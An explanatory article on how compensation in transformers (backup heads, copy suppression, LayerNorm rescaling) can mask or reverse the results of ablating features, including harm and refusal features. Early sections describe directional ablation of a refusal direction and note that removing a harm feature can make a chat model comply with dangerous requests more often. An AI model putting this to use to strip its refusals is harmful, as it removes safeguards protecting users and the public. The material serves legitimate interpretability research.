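# How compensation inside language models can reverse the result of ablating a safety-relevant feature

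## Ablating a feature, and how the result can come out reversed

Researchers use ablation to find out what one part of a neural network does. They run the network on an input, run it again with that part's contribution removed, and compare the outputs. In AI safety, the part is often an internal representation of harmful requests, deception or dangerous knowledge. If a behaviour weakens when the representation is removed, researchers usually infer that the representation was helping to produce it.

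That reasoning can fail because everything downstream of the removed part keeps working, but with different inputs. Later parts often make up for some of the loss, which researchers call self-repair. Self-repair usually causes masking, in which ablation makes a part look less important than it is. In a reversal, which is less common, the later parts overcompensate, and the behaviour the researcher expected to weaken becomes stronger. A reversal can involve a single component, whose removal raises an output score it seemed to support, or the behaviour of a whole model, as when a chat model complies with dangerous requests more often after losing a feature that researchers associate with harm. Finding a reversal in one component is not evidence that the model's behaviour will also reverse.

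### How a transformer adds up its answer

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step they predict the next one. Nearly all of them are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is hundreds long in small models and can reach tens of thousands in large ones, and sends it through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the property that matters most here: each layer adds its result to the vector and leaves what was there in place. They call the running total the residual stream. If z is the stream at one token, then

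z after the layer = z before the layer + a + m

where a comes from the layer's attention heads and m from its MLP (multilayer perceptron). An attention head moves information from the streams of earlier tokens into the stream of the current one, and the heads of a layer work side by side, each adding its own output. The MLP consists of thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes one number from the stream at its own position and adds a fixed vector multiplied by that number. After the last layer the model rescales the stream and multiplies it by a matrix, the unembedding, which yields one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a higher logit makes a token more probable.

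Because the stream is a sum, each logit is also a sum, apart from the rescaling, and a researcher can calculate how much any head or neuron added to it. A layer's output stays in the stream for later layers to use until another component cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of this cancelling in neurons and heads that read a piece of information and add its negative.

Single neurons rarely match single concepts, because a model represents more concepts than its stream has dimensions. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the stream that track a concept, commonly using a sparse autoencoder (SAE). *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) describes an encoder that turns the stream vector into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero on any given input, and a decoder that rebuilds an approximation of the vector from that list.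 Each entry in the list is a feature with its own fixed decoder vector. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and few active entries. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) points out that the resulting features are not guaranteed to be a complete inventory. Deleting "the harm feature" therefore may not remove everything the model represents about harm.

### What takes the place of the removed part

Every ablation replaces a component's output with some other value, because the rest of the network still needs an input. Zero ablation uses zeros. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over many inputs. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), which compares six ablation methods, takes this average over 20,000 samples for each token position. Resample ablation uses the component's output on a different input.

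*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) repeats an old objection to zero ablation, that zero is an arbitrary value and can push the model far from its usual states. Mean and resample ablation keep the model closer to those states, but they remove only the information that varies across the chosen inputs. If a researcher replaces a harm feature with its average over uniformly harmful prompts, the ablation removes almost none of the harm signal.

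Directional ablation edits the residual stream directly. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), the direction r is the average stream vector on prompts that the model should refuse minus the average on benign prompts, scaled to length one. Ablation replaces the stream vector x with x − (x·r)r, which removes the component of x along r. Steering instead adds αr to x, where α sets the strength. To ablate a single SAE feature, Liu and Deng subtract its decoder vector, multiplied by its current activation, from the stream once, at one layer.

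These methods all change the component by an amount that depends on the prompt. Mean ablation even increases a feature on prompts where the feature is below its average. For that reason, *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) places all such interventions on one signed scale.

### Direct effect and total effect

A component's direct effect is what it adds to the output score with every later part frozen at its normal value. Its total effect is the change in the score when the component changes and every later part can change in response. Ablation, as researchers normally do it, measures the total effect.

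One would expect the total effect to be at least as large as the direct one, since removing a component also starves whatever depended on it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, ran the comparison on a 7-billion-parameter model and found the opposite for most layers and prompts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, turn the gap into a measure:

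self-repair = change in the logit − change in the component's direct effect

Their example is a head that adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token. If ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, then self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, meaning the rest of the model made up for three fifths of the head's contribution.

Studies often score a task by a logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer this measure to raw probabilities, because the same change in logits can shift a probability by very different amounts depending on its starting value. They also warn that the difference can rise only because the wrong answer's logit fell. Damage that flattens all the logits can then look like an improvement, so anyone who reports a reversal in a logit difference needs to show the two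 logits separately.

### The arithmetic of masking and reversal

Take a feature that is active with strength f. It promotes some behaviour with weight d, so its own write adds df to the score for that behaviour. It also excites a suppressor further on, a component that writes against the same behaviour, and the suppressor takes away sf. The net contribution is

df − sf = (d − s)f

Ablation sets f to zero, which removes both terms and changes the score by −(d − s)f. If d exceeds s, the behaviour weakens, though by less than df. If the two are equal, the behaviour doesn't change. If s exceeds d, the behaviour gets stronger. The table shows examples with invented numbers, using f = 2 and d = 1.

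| Suppressor weight s | Feature's own push | Suppressor's push | Net score before ablation | Change after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2.0 | 0 | +2.0 | −2.0 |
| 0.7 | +2.0 | −1.4 | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| 1.0 | +2.0 | −2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.4 | +2.0 | −2.8 | −0.8 | +0.8 |

The feature's direct effect is the same in every row. Someone who looked only at this effect would conclude each time that the feature promotes the behaviour and predict that ablating it would cause a drop of 2.0.

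The ablation in the bottom row correctly measures the feature's overall influence on the behaviour, which is negative with the suppressor in place. The mistake is to infer from "this feature writes in favour of the behaviour" that "removing it will reduce the behaviour". In a linear model like this one, if ablating the feature raises the behaviour, adding more of the feature should lower it. If ablation and positive steering both raise the behaviour, the response is not linear, and this simple sum does not account for it.

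Ablating only the feature cannot show whether a suppressor is involved. Heimersheim and Nanda contrast two circuits. In one, A affects the output only through B. In the other, A affects the output directly, while B also takes input from A and boosts or cancels the signal. Swapping A's value gives the same result in both cases. Path patching, which changes only what A sends to one chosen target, distinguishes them because only the second circuit has a direct path from A to the output.

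A backup head does little for a task while the usual heads are working but contributes an amount b once they are gone, so ablation changes the score by −df + b. Heimersheim and Nanda compare this arrangement to an OR gate, where either input is enough. In the cases they describe, the backup restores less than was lost, so the effect shrinks without changing sign. McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to show that two different mechanisms can produce the same null result. In both versions, a component contributes x. In the first, a later part always cancels whatever the component contributes, so the output is zero with or without the component. In the second, a later part stays silent until the component fails and then supplies the missing amount, so the output is always x. Ablating the component has no effect on the output in either version, even though only the second is a working mechanism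 with a backup.

### Why negative feedback alone only masks

A suppressor that cancels only part of a signal weakens the effect of ablating that signal but does not reverse it. Suppose the suppressor cancels a fraction k of whatever signal x reaches it. The remainder, (1 − k)x, has the same sign as x for any k below one, so removing x still lowers the output, but by less. With k = 0.7, a signal that would have raised the output by 10 raises it by 3, and ablating it lowers the output by 3 instead of 10.

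Stacking suppressors in successive layers does not change the sign either, provided that each one cancels a share of what the previous one left. Three suppressors at k = 0.4 leave 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22% of the original signal. Heads within one layer can change the sign because they all respond to the same stream at the same time. If three heads each cancel 40% of the original signal, together they cancel 120% and leave −20%, so the layer overcorrects even though no single head does.

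In a true feedback loop the suppressor responds to the output and acts back on it. The output y then satisfies y = x − ky, which gives y = x/(1 + k). This keeps the sign of x for every positive k, however large. At k = 3 the loop leaves a quarter of the push, while a suppressor that simply took three times x away would leave −2x. (A loop that acts in separate steps may fail to settle at such a gain and swing back and forth instead.)

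In a single forward pass of a transformer, the computation that produces one next token, information runs only from earlier layers to later ones. McGrath and colleagues describe a "negative-feedback/erasure effect" in late MLP layers, but they measured feed-forward inhibition, in which an early part excites the behaviour and also excites a later part that inhibits it. The (1 − k)x formula therefore applies within a pass, and the gain k can in principle exceed one and flip the sign.

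Feed-forward inhibition is common in these models. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) describes SAE directions that track whether a model recognises a person or thing, and finds that these directions disrupt later heads that normally fetch facts about it. Steering along them can make a model refuse questions about entities it knows, or invent facts about ones it does not. In a related case from Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, a model answered a set of multiple-choice questions with 100% accuracy, but its accuracy dropped to 48.1% when researchers added harmful intent to the questions. They found that harm-detection and refusal features together lowered the model's attention to the correct answer.

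Inhibition is also easy to overlook. *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (Hamblin, Saha and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this for vision models with an imagined banana detector that must not activate on a duck's bill. The detector's inhibitory connections matter only on images that both excite and inhibit it, because the network discards negative values anyway. Similarly, ablating a suppressor in a language model should have little effect on prompts that give it nothing to suppress.

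### Loops through text, and loops through training

Real feedback arises once a model writes more than one token, because each token becomes input for the next pass. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, studied such a loop by asking models everyday "explain how" questions while steering them toward an unrelated SAE feature. In 3.8% of responses, Llama-3.3-70B broke off with a phrase like "wait, that's not right", started again and did better, although the steering was still on. Without steering, there were no such restarts in 7,892 trials.

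Much of this correction works through the text. An unsteered copy of the model, given an off-topic opening, corrected itself 7 to 13.5% of the time, more often than the steered model did. But the researchers estimate that recent on-topic tokens account for only about half of the quality of the answer after the correction. When they zeroed 26 features linked to self-correction, the share of responses with a restart fell from 7.4% to 5.5%. The recovery was also partial. In one example, the answer's score rose from 0 to 75 out of 100, but the answer still contained a stray remark about optics. This fits the loop formula, which predicts a weaker disturbance with the same sign. Because compensation can work through the text as well as within a forward pass, a study of whole answers mixes the two kinds, while a study of single next-token scores measures only the second.

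Relearning changes the model's weights, unlike the processes described so far. Compensation appears in the same forward pass as the ablation and disappears when the researcher removes the ablation. Relearning happens when someone trains the model further after an ablation or an attempt to make it forget something. If lost knowledge comes back after this training, that may show that the knowledge was never fully gone, but it doesn't show whether later layers were compensating for a missing part before the training.

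### What it takes to get a reversal

Ablating a feature can reverse the result within one forward pass only if some further condition holds. The simplest is a gain above one, meaning that compensation exceeds the direct effect of the removed component. Rushing and Nanda saw this on individual tokens, where ablating a helpful head sometimes improved the prediction. They describe self-repair as very noisy from token to token, so overcorrection on a few tokens does not mean that ablating the head improves predictions on average.

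A threshold can also reverse the result. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a feature adds 1 to the behaviour for each unit of its strength, and that a suppressor subtracts 3 for each unit of strength above 1. On prompts where the feature's strength is 0.8, the net effect is +0.8 and ablation lowers the behaviour, but where the strength is 2, the net effect is 2 − 3 = −1 and ablation raises it. An experimenter who averaged over equal numbers of both kinds of prompt would report a change of +0.1 and probably conclude that the feature does nothing.

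This pattern also occurs in gene regulation. *Nonlinear delay differential equations and their application to modeling biological network motifs* defines an incoherent feed-forward loop as a circuit in which X activates Z along one path and represses it along another. *Hierarchical and Dynamic Regulation of Defense-Responsive Specialized Metabolism* describes an example from plant defence, in which one protein activates both a target gene and that gene's repressor. In such circuits, the target's activity can rise and then fall as the activator increases, so long as the repressor keeps responding at high activator levels. The analogy proves nothing about transformers, but it does show that a simple circuit can produce an effect that reverses with dose.

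A reversal can also occur when a feature affects the behaviour in two opposing ways. A feature for harmful content may help a model write such content competently while also making it more likely to refuse. Ablating the feature may then slightly reduce the model's knowledge but make it answer far more often. Because the feature's suppressing effect is on the decision to answer at all, the scores of particular words in the answer can fall even though the model produces harmful content more often.

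One route involves no suppressor whatever. Before the unembedding, the model divides the stream by a measure of its overall size. Removing a component usually makes the stream smaller, so the division inflates everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda give the resulting change for a head with nothing but this rescaling after it:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

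where S and S′ are the sizes before and after. Put in invented values: an original logit of 15, a ratio of 1.05 and a lost direct effect of 0.5. The first term is +0.75 and the second −0.525, so the logit goes up by 0.225 although the head was helping. Rushing and Nanda observed such rises under zero ablation, which disturbs the size of the stream the most, and they suggest avoiding zero ablation or holding the scale fixed. A reversal that vanishes with the scale fixed is an artefact of the method. The logits of other tokens rise in the same proportion, so it may not even make the correct token more likely.

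### What a feature fires on and what it writes

The remaining explanation, and perhaps the easiest to miss, is that the label was wrong. Researchers usually name an SAE feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. Liu and Deng object that such a name describes only when the feature fires, which the encoder determines. The decoder vector determines what the feature writes into the residual stream, which may concern something else. A feature that fires on requests for weapons instructions might write toward weapons vocabulary, toward an apology and a refusal, or in a form that only some later head uses.

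Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured how often a feature's input and output sides agree. They sampled 100 features from each layer of two Gemma 2 models and gave each two scores. The input score is high when the tokens that activate the feature match the tokens its decoder vector points to. The output score is high when turning the feature up makes those tokens more likely. Few features scored high on both. Input scores were high in early layers, output scores were high in late layers, and both were low in middle layers. Steering with one early feature that fires on the word "primary" had no useful effect, and at high strength the model just repeated "school", as though continuing the phrase. After the researchers discarded features with low output scores, steering worked two to three times as well.

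A feature's effect on the model's output is at least partly predictable from the weights. Liu and Deng selected features whose decoder vectors point to a coherent cluster of tokens. About a quarter of the features in the Gemma models met their cut-offs. Ablating one of these features changed the logit of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for comparison features from the same layer. Most features, however, have no plain token-level interpretation. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) notes that in earlier studies, the effects of steering varied from prompt to prompt and were sometimes the opposite of what was intended.

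Ablating a feature can increase a behaviour it was expected to reduce, either because the feature was mislabelled or because a suppressor later in the model overcompensated. Measuring the feature's direct effect helps to separate these explanations. If the behaviour is compliance, for example, a mislabelled feature may itself write toward refusal, so its direct effect opposes compliance and no compensation is involved. If later components are responsible, the direct effect supports compliance and only the total effect has the opposite sign. This check is weakest for features in early and middle layers, which act mostly through other components and may have almost no direct effect to measure. Ahmad and colleagues add that knowing what a direction writes is not enough to establish its causal role, because they found that some directions that write words for truth or falsity worked against the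 model's correct verdict.

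## Backup heads and copy suppression in single-task circuit studies

The first known case of self-repair in a language model comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The paper studies how GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, works out who receives something, a task called indirect object identification. For example, the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". John, the subject, appears twice and Mary, the indirect object, appears once, so a model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the repeated one and writing the other.

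The researchers generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They scored the model by the correct name's logit minus the repeated name's. This difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, and the correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them.

### Heads that write for and against the answer

Wang and colleagues used path patching to find the heads that act on the output. They paired each prompt with a copy containing three unrelated names, so that nothing in the copy indicates which name should come next. For one head at a time, they replaced its output in the original run with its output from the copy, while holding all other attention heads at their original values. The change could then reach the logits only directly or through the MLPs, so the result is close to the head's direct effect.

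Only a few heads in the last layers made a large difference. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer number first, both numbers counted from zero) lowered the logit difference sharply. These three heads put an average of 59% of their attention on the correct name. The researchers also calculated what each head would write if it attended to a single name. For these three, that name was among the five tokens the head promoted most in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers called these heads name movers because each copies the name it attends to into the prediction.

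Patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 raised the logit difference. These heads, called negative name movers, attend to Mary as the name movers do, but their output lowers Mary's logit instead of raising it. Wang and colleagues guessed that such heads make the model's predictions less confident because training penalises confident mistakes heavily.

The full circuit has 26 heads. Some earlier heads detect that a name repeats, and others use that information to turn the name movers' attention away from John.

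### Removing the name movers

Wang and colleagues took the three heads that seemed to do most of the writing and replaced their outputs with averages over the three-name prompts, taking a separate average for each template. The logit difference fell by only 5%, though removing heads with that role should ruin the model's performance.

The researchers then repeated the path patching on the damaged model and found that heads that had mattered little before were now the main contributors to the answer. They kept the eight that had an effect above 2% and did not already belong to another group, a choice they describe as arbitrary, and named them backup name movers. In the intact model, four of them behave much like the name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and two attend mainly to John.

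Both negative name movers also suppressed the correct name less than before, and one of them, 10.7, now promoted it. The recovery therefore came partly from weaker suppression and partly from heads that began to promote the correct name.

Later reruns found a loss larger than 5%, though still small. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured a drop of 0.28 from a starting value of 2.57, or about 11%. *Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) showed, by removing whole groups of heads, that the backup heads matter far more than ablating them alone suggests. On one template, removing the name movers lowered the logit difference by 0.463 and removing the backups lowered it by 0.350. Removing both groups lowered it by 1.869, more than the 0.813 expected if the two effects were independent. Removing the backups therefore has four times the effect once the name movers are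 gone (1.406 against 0.350), and ablating either group alone understates what it can do. Gong and colleagues turned this kind of comparison into a search method that recovers the known backup heads more reliably than scores from the intact model.

An appendix by Wang and colleagues also reports what looks like a small reversal in a single component. They ablated all heads outside the circuit, then removed the name movers one after another. Removing 9.9 and then 10.0 lowered the logit difference to 1.91, but removing 9.6 as well raised it to 2.11, although 9.6 writes in favour of the correct name. This evidence is thin because the same table gives 2.62 for the intact circuit, whereas the figures in the main text imply 3.10, a discrepancy larger than the rise.

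### How copy suppression works

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) helps explain why training would produce heads that write against the right answer. It studies head 10.7 on ordinary web text, where the word a model would otherwise repeat is often wrong.

One example is the phrase "All's fair in love and". Earlier layers predict "love", a word already in the context, and write this prediction into the residual stream. The prediction causes head 10.7 to attend back to the earlier "love". The head's output then lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war". The suppression therefore depends on a signal from earlier layers. In another example, a sentence about Adobe users who picked easy-to-guess passwords, the head suppresses a second "Adobe" just before "passwords".

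McDougall and colleagues checked both parts of the mechanism in the model's weights. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose logits the head lowers most. For 95.7%, a prediction of a token draws the head's attention to that same token more than to any other. They also sampled web text from the 5% of predictions that the head improved most, and about 80% of the sampled cases met their criteria for copy suppression.

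To estimate how much of the head's behaviour this accounts for, they deleted everything else it does. They kept its attention only to the 5% of context tokens that earlier layers predicted most strongly. From each of those tokens, they kept only the part of the head's output that lowers the token's own logit. They then compared the resulting change in the model's predictions with the change from ablating the head's entire direct effect:

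share explained = 1 − (change when only copy suppression remains) / (change when the direct effect is ablated)

They measured both changes by KL divergence, which quantifies how far one probability distribution departs from another. The share came to 76.9%.

The figure of about three quarters depends a good deal on the metric. Using loss, the prediction error that training minimises, McDougall and colleagues got 82% for the net effect but only 45% when they counted the size of each change regardless of direction. Their filters also preserved more than half the effect of many other heads, so a high score is not unique to copy suppression. In a stricter test, they rebuilt the head's attention using only the directions that represent predicted tokens. This recovered 25% of the effect, or 61% after they allowed for related words and fitted adjustments for each token. Copy suppression does appear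 to be the head's main function, but "about three quarters" is a rough estimate.

Across web text, the head improves predictions on average, but it makes individual predictions worse almost as often as it makes them better. It also restrains the model's confidence, to the point that removing its direct effect turns the model from slightly overconfident to underconfident. In the Mary and John prompts, the word that earlier heads copy is the correct answer, so the head makes that answer less likely.

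### When the name movers' signal disappears

The same mechanism explains why the negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, suppress "Mary" less when the name movers are ablated. Normally the name movers write "Mary" into the residual stream, which causes the negative heads to attend to the "Mary" token and lower its logit. Without that signal, they attend to it less.

McDougall and colleagues tested this by changing only what the negative heads receive from the name movers, substituting values from prompts with three unrelated names. Afterwards the negative heads attended almost equally to Mary and to the first John. The remaining gap in attention was 0.08 for 10.7 and 0.0006 for 11.10. A head that lowers both names by the same amount does nothing to the difference between them, so its opposition lapses. (Equal treatment predicts a contribution near zero, so it doesn't fully explain why Wang and colleagues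 saw 10.7 turn positive.)

To see how much of the self-repair comes from this lapse, McDougall and colleagues measured each later head's contribution to the logit difference before and after ablating the name movers. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total change.

Backup heads also contribute. When the name movers stop copying Mary, the correct name, backup heads attend to it more and raise its logit, while negative heads attend to it less and stop lowering its logit.

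Erramilli's measurements show how large the lapse is. They cover 128 pairs of names in eight versions of the prompt, under mean ablation.

| Heads removed | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|
| Three name movers | −0.304 |
| Two negative heads | +2.270 |
| All five | +0.136 |

The first two rows sum to a rise of 1.966, but the actual rise in the third was only 0.136 because the negative heads had little left to suppress. Removing the negative heads produces a rise of 2.270 when the name movers are intact, but only 0.440 when the name movers have already been removed, so about four fifths of the negative heads' effect depended on the name movers.

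The table also shows that removing the name movers causes a drop of 0.304 when the negative heads are present and 2.134 when they are absent. Ablating only the name movers would therefore reveal about a seventh of the larger effect. This masking is severe even though the backup heads were available in both cases.

Erramilli's zero-ablation figures imply a slight reversal. Removing the negative heads raised the logit difference by 2.335, and removing all five heads raised it by 0.769. Given the reported interaction of 1.681, removing the three name movers alone raised it by about 0.12, so heads that write the correct answer would appear to do slight harm. But the rescaling artefact of zero ablation could produce such a rise, and the effect has the opposite sign under mean ablation. The result is therefore more a reason for caution about the choice of replacement value than a finding about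 the heads.

Copy suppression also weakens gradually as more of the signal it opposes is removed. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) studies heads that retrieve information from earlier in the text in Pythia-410M, a model with 410 million parameters. Removing the first ten of these heads one at a time reduced copy suppression towards zero, while the net contribution of backup heads grew. Cutting only the direct connection from the retrieval heads to the copy-suppression and backup heads also weakened copy suppression, but it did not activate the backup heads, which seem to respond to changes in the wider computation.

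This agrees with a limit that McDougall and colleagues found in their own account. In the simplest version of that account, a suppressing head responds to the direction in the residual stream that represents the predicted word. But in GPT-2 small, where head 10.7 attends depended slightly more on other information in the name movers' output than on that direction, and most backup heads hardly depended on the direction at all. What triggers a backup head remains unclear. Ahmad and colleagues later found that all seven heads in this circuit whose response follows their dose law, including backup heads, already oppose the name movers' signal in the intact model.

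Suppressors can also hide each other's effects. In the isolated circuit that Wang and colleagues studied, removing head 10.7 alone left the logit difference at 3.27, and removing 11.10 alone left it at 3.13, but removing both raised it to 4.07. The likely reason is copy suppression. Head 11.10 suppresses a word more when the word is more strongly predicted, and 10.7 lowers that prediction, so removing 10.7 makes 11.10 suppress the word more. A researcher who ablated the two heads separately could conclude that neither matters much.

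### Why the sign depends on the attended word

A negative head lowers the logit of the token it attends to, so ablating the head raises that logit. The effect on task performance depends on whether that token is the correct answer. In GPT-2 small, the negative heads attend to Mary, the correct answer, so removing them improves the score.

*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) describes the opposite case in models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. Its task also requires choosing the correct name over a repeated one. In each fully trained model, the main suppressing head attends strongly to the second occurrence of the repeated name, with average attention of 0.93, 0.34 and 0.53 respectively. The head lowers the wrong answer's score, so replacing its output with an average weakens the model's preference for the right answer. The researchers selected these heads because replacing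 them hurt performance most, so the direction of the effect was guaranteed, but the attention measurements show the reason for it.

Two researchers who each tested one suppressing head on one task, but in different models, might therefore disagree about whether that kind of head is harmful or essential. Changing the prompts could produce the same disagreement within a single model, if it changed which word earlier layers were about to copy. A finding that removing a head improves the answer depends on the prompts as well as the head, and it does not carry over to prompts where the head attends elsewhere.

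### A sign change in GPT-Neo

The sign can also depend on which other heads are present. The example comes from forum comments about the origin of backup heads. Wang and colleagues had suggested dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so trains it to cope without them. Arora, in *All of Aryaman Arora's Comments + Replies*, also thought dropout was responsible and noted that GPT-Neo, a model of similar size, had apparently been trained without it. Arthur Conmy, a co-author of both *Interpretability in the Wild* and *Copy Suppression*, replied with a quick test on GPT-Neo.

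Conmy gave GPT-Neo ten random tokens followed by the same ten again. Four heads in layer 6 attended in the pattern of induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and so can predict a repeated sequence. Ablating head 6.1 increased the loss, as expected of a useful head. Ablating the other three, 6.0, 6.6 and 6.11, decreased it, so they appeared to make the predictions worse. But after 6.1 was ablated, ablating those three increased the loss.

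Ablating a fourth head thus changed the three heads from harmful to helpful. Conmy guessed that the model uses their outputs differently in the two situations, which would be a form of compensation. He concluded that compensation still occurs without dropout, but less of it.

Conmy offered this as a current impression in a forum comment about one layer of one model on artificial text, so it doesn't establish a mechanism. It is still a useful example, because a researcher ablating one head at a time would have classified three of the four heads as harmful, and that classification would no longer have held once the fourth head was missing. McDougall and colleagues provide some firmer evidence on dropout. They found copy suppression in Pythia models trained without dropout, although it was weaker than in GPT-2.

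### Limits of the circuit studies

Most of these results come from small models and from prompts with two names and one correct next word, though some evidence suggests the mechanisms are more general. Head 10.7 suppresses the next token in repeated random sequences more than any other head in GPT-2 small, so its behaviour is not specific to names. In GPT-2 medium, the two heads that best fit the attention pattern of copy suppression were among the three that most opposed the correct name. However, McDougall and colleagues say they have no mechanistic understanding of copy suppression in larger models, and they found that the details of self-repair on the same task differed between models. These studies do not estimate how common either mechanism is.

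The way researchers found the backup heads is a further limitation. Wang and colleagues removed the name movers, looked for heads whose effects were now large, and labeled them backup heads. Every head selected this way will appear to compensate. The procedure also compares only two states, with the name movers present or absent, so it cannot show whether a backup head switches on after a failure or was already responding to the name movers before the ablation.

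The circuit is also incomplete. Wang and colleagues focused on attention heads and left the MLPs mostly unexplained, but removing every MLP after the first layer made the model prefer the wrong name, with a logit difference of −1.1. They also searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the isolated circuit and the full model differently. The largest gap they found was 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Some of what keeps the full model working when heads are removed must therefore lie outside the circuit's 26 heads.

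The reversals in these studies concern the contributions of particular heads, and they need not change the model's answer. GPT-2 small already prefers the correct name in 99.3% of prompts, and removing its negative heads strengthens that preference.

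## Measurements across many heads, layers and model sizes

The circuit studies examined a few heads on one kind of sentence, so they could not show how common compensation is or how much of a loss it usually offsets. Broader surveys have since found that compensation is widespread and usually partial, though in one study it exceeded the loss in three of six models.

### Removing whole layers from a 7-billion-parameter model

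McGrath and colleagues removed each attention layer and each MLP layer in turn from a 32-layer model in Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which should continue with "baseball". For each removal, they recorded the change in the logit of the token that the intact model ranked first.

They measured a layer's direct effect by multiplying its output by the unembedding, with the final rescaling held at its normal value. They measured its total effect with resample ablation, using replacements from 15 other prompts. They also subtracted the average logit over the whole vocabulary, so that a shift affecting every token equally would not count.

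When McGrath and colleagues removed attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the leading token than before, while the other attention layers barely changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off, though they note that the model ends up weaker on average. Several late MLP layers, which lower the leading token's logit in the intact model, also lowered it less once layer 18 was no longer raising it. The recovery therefore came from both a stronger backup and weaker suppression, as in the name task in GPT-2 small.

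To measure compensation over all prompts, the researchers added up the changes in the direct effects of every later layer and compared the total with the direct effect of the removed layer. When a layer in the middle of the network was removed, the later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23, the later layers restored more when the removed layer normally contributed more, and a straight line relating the two quantities explained 92% of the variation between prompts. The slope of this line was below one at every layer after the thirteenth, so on average compensation masked part of the effect of ablating these layers but did not reverse it.

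When early layers were ablated, the compensation came mostly from attention layers, but by layer 23 nearly all of it came from MLP layers that suppressed the leading token less. Comparing direct and total effects is uninformative at either end of the network. Early layers have almost no direct effect because they act through later ones, and the last layers have few layers after them that could respond.

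These results make total effect a poor guide to importance. McGrath and colleagues point out that the more important components may be the ones that best withstand ablation. An automated search that removes the components with the smallest total effects could therefore discard a layer that contributes heavily to the intact model's output.

### Removing single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda tested smaller ablations on more varied text, removing one attention head at a time instead of a whole layer, and using a million tokens from the Pile instead of factual prompts. The Pile is the text collection used to train the Pythia models. They used resample ablation with unrelated text and calculated self-repair with the formula given earlier. If the value is negative for a helpful head, later components also did worse without it, which Rushing and Nanda treat as breakage.

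Most heads have a direct effect on only a few tokens, so an average over all text mostly covers tokens where a head has little direct effect. Rushing and Nanda therefore examined each head on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Many heads in the later layers of Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models showed self-repair on these tokens, and the amount varied widely between heads. The repair was incomplete on average, so removing a head usually still caused a small loss.

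Repair varies widely around these averages. Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 individual tokens for several heads in Pythia-410M. Two of the heads were repaired on average, but the repair on individual tokens ranged from almost nothing to more than the whole direct effect. For another, head 20.14, the direct effect was often large but had no clear relation to the change in the logit. They had suspected that such noise in the Chinchilla results came from removing entire layers, but it also appeared when they removed single heads. They conclude that no simple rule, such as "late heads are 70% repaired", describes the data.

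Each case of overcorrection in these plots is a reversal in a single component, but only for one token. Some of the scatter may also come from the replacement values, since McGrath and colleagues found that the effect of a resample ablation varied substantially between replacements. A reversal is convincing only if it remains after averaging over many prompts and replacements.

The noise matters less for studies that only sort components into important and unimportant. Rushing and Nanda note that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so even a large fractional error rarely changes which ones stand out. Borderline components are more likely to be misclassified, because the amount of repair differs between them.

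### How much comes from rescaling

Rushing and Nanda split the self-repair of each head into contributions from later attention heads, later MLP layers and the final rescaling:

self-repair = changes in later heads' direct effects + changes in later MLPs' direct effects + effect of LayerNorm

This rescaling is called LayerNorm. Its role is easiest to see in attention heads from the last layer of a Pythia model. Attention and the MLP run in parallel in these models, so LayerNorm is the only component after such a head that can compensate for its ablation. Several of these heads still showed self-repair.

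This happens because a head with a large direct effect usually writes in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream smaller. On the tokens where head 11.2 in Pythia-160M mattered most, the stream shrank 90.66% of the time under resample ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Even a fall of about 2% in the scale matters, because it widens a 10-logit gap between two tokens by 0.2 logits, and Rushing and Nanda already regard a direct effect of one logit as significant for a head.

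The paper's introduction describes LayerNorm as accounting for about 30% of self-repair, but the calculation divides by the head's direct effect. It also caps the result for each token between 0 and 100% before averaging, because a few tokens with tiny direct effects would otherwise dominate the average. The researchers acknowledge that the figure might instead mean that rescaling exceeds the head's whole direct effect in about 30% of cases. They offer it as a sign that the mechanism matters rather than as a precise measurement.

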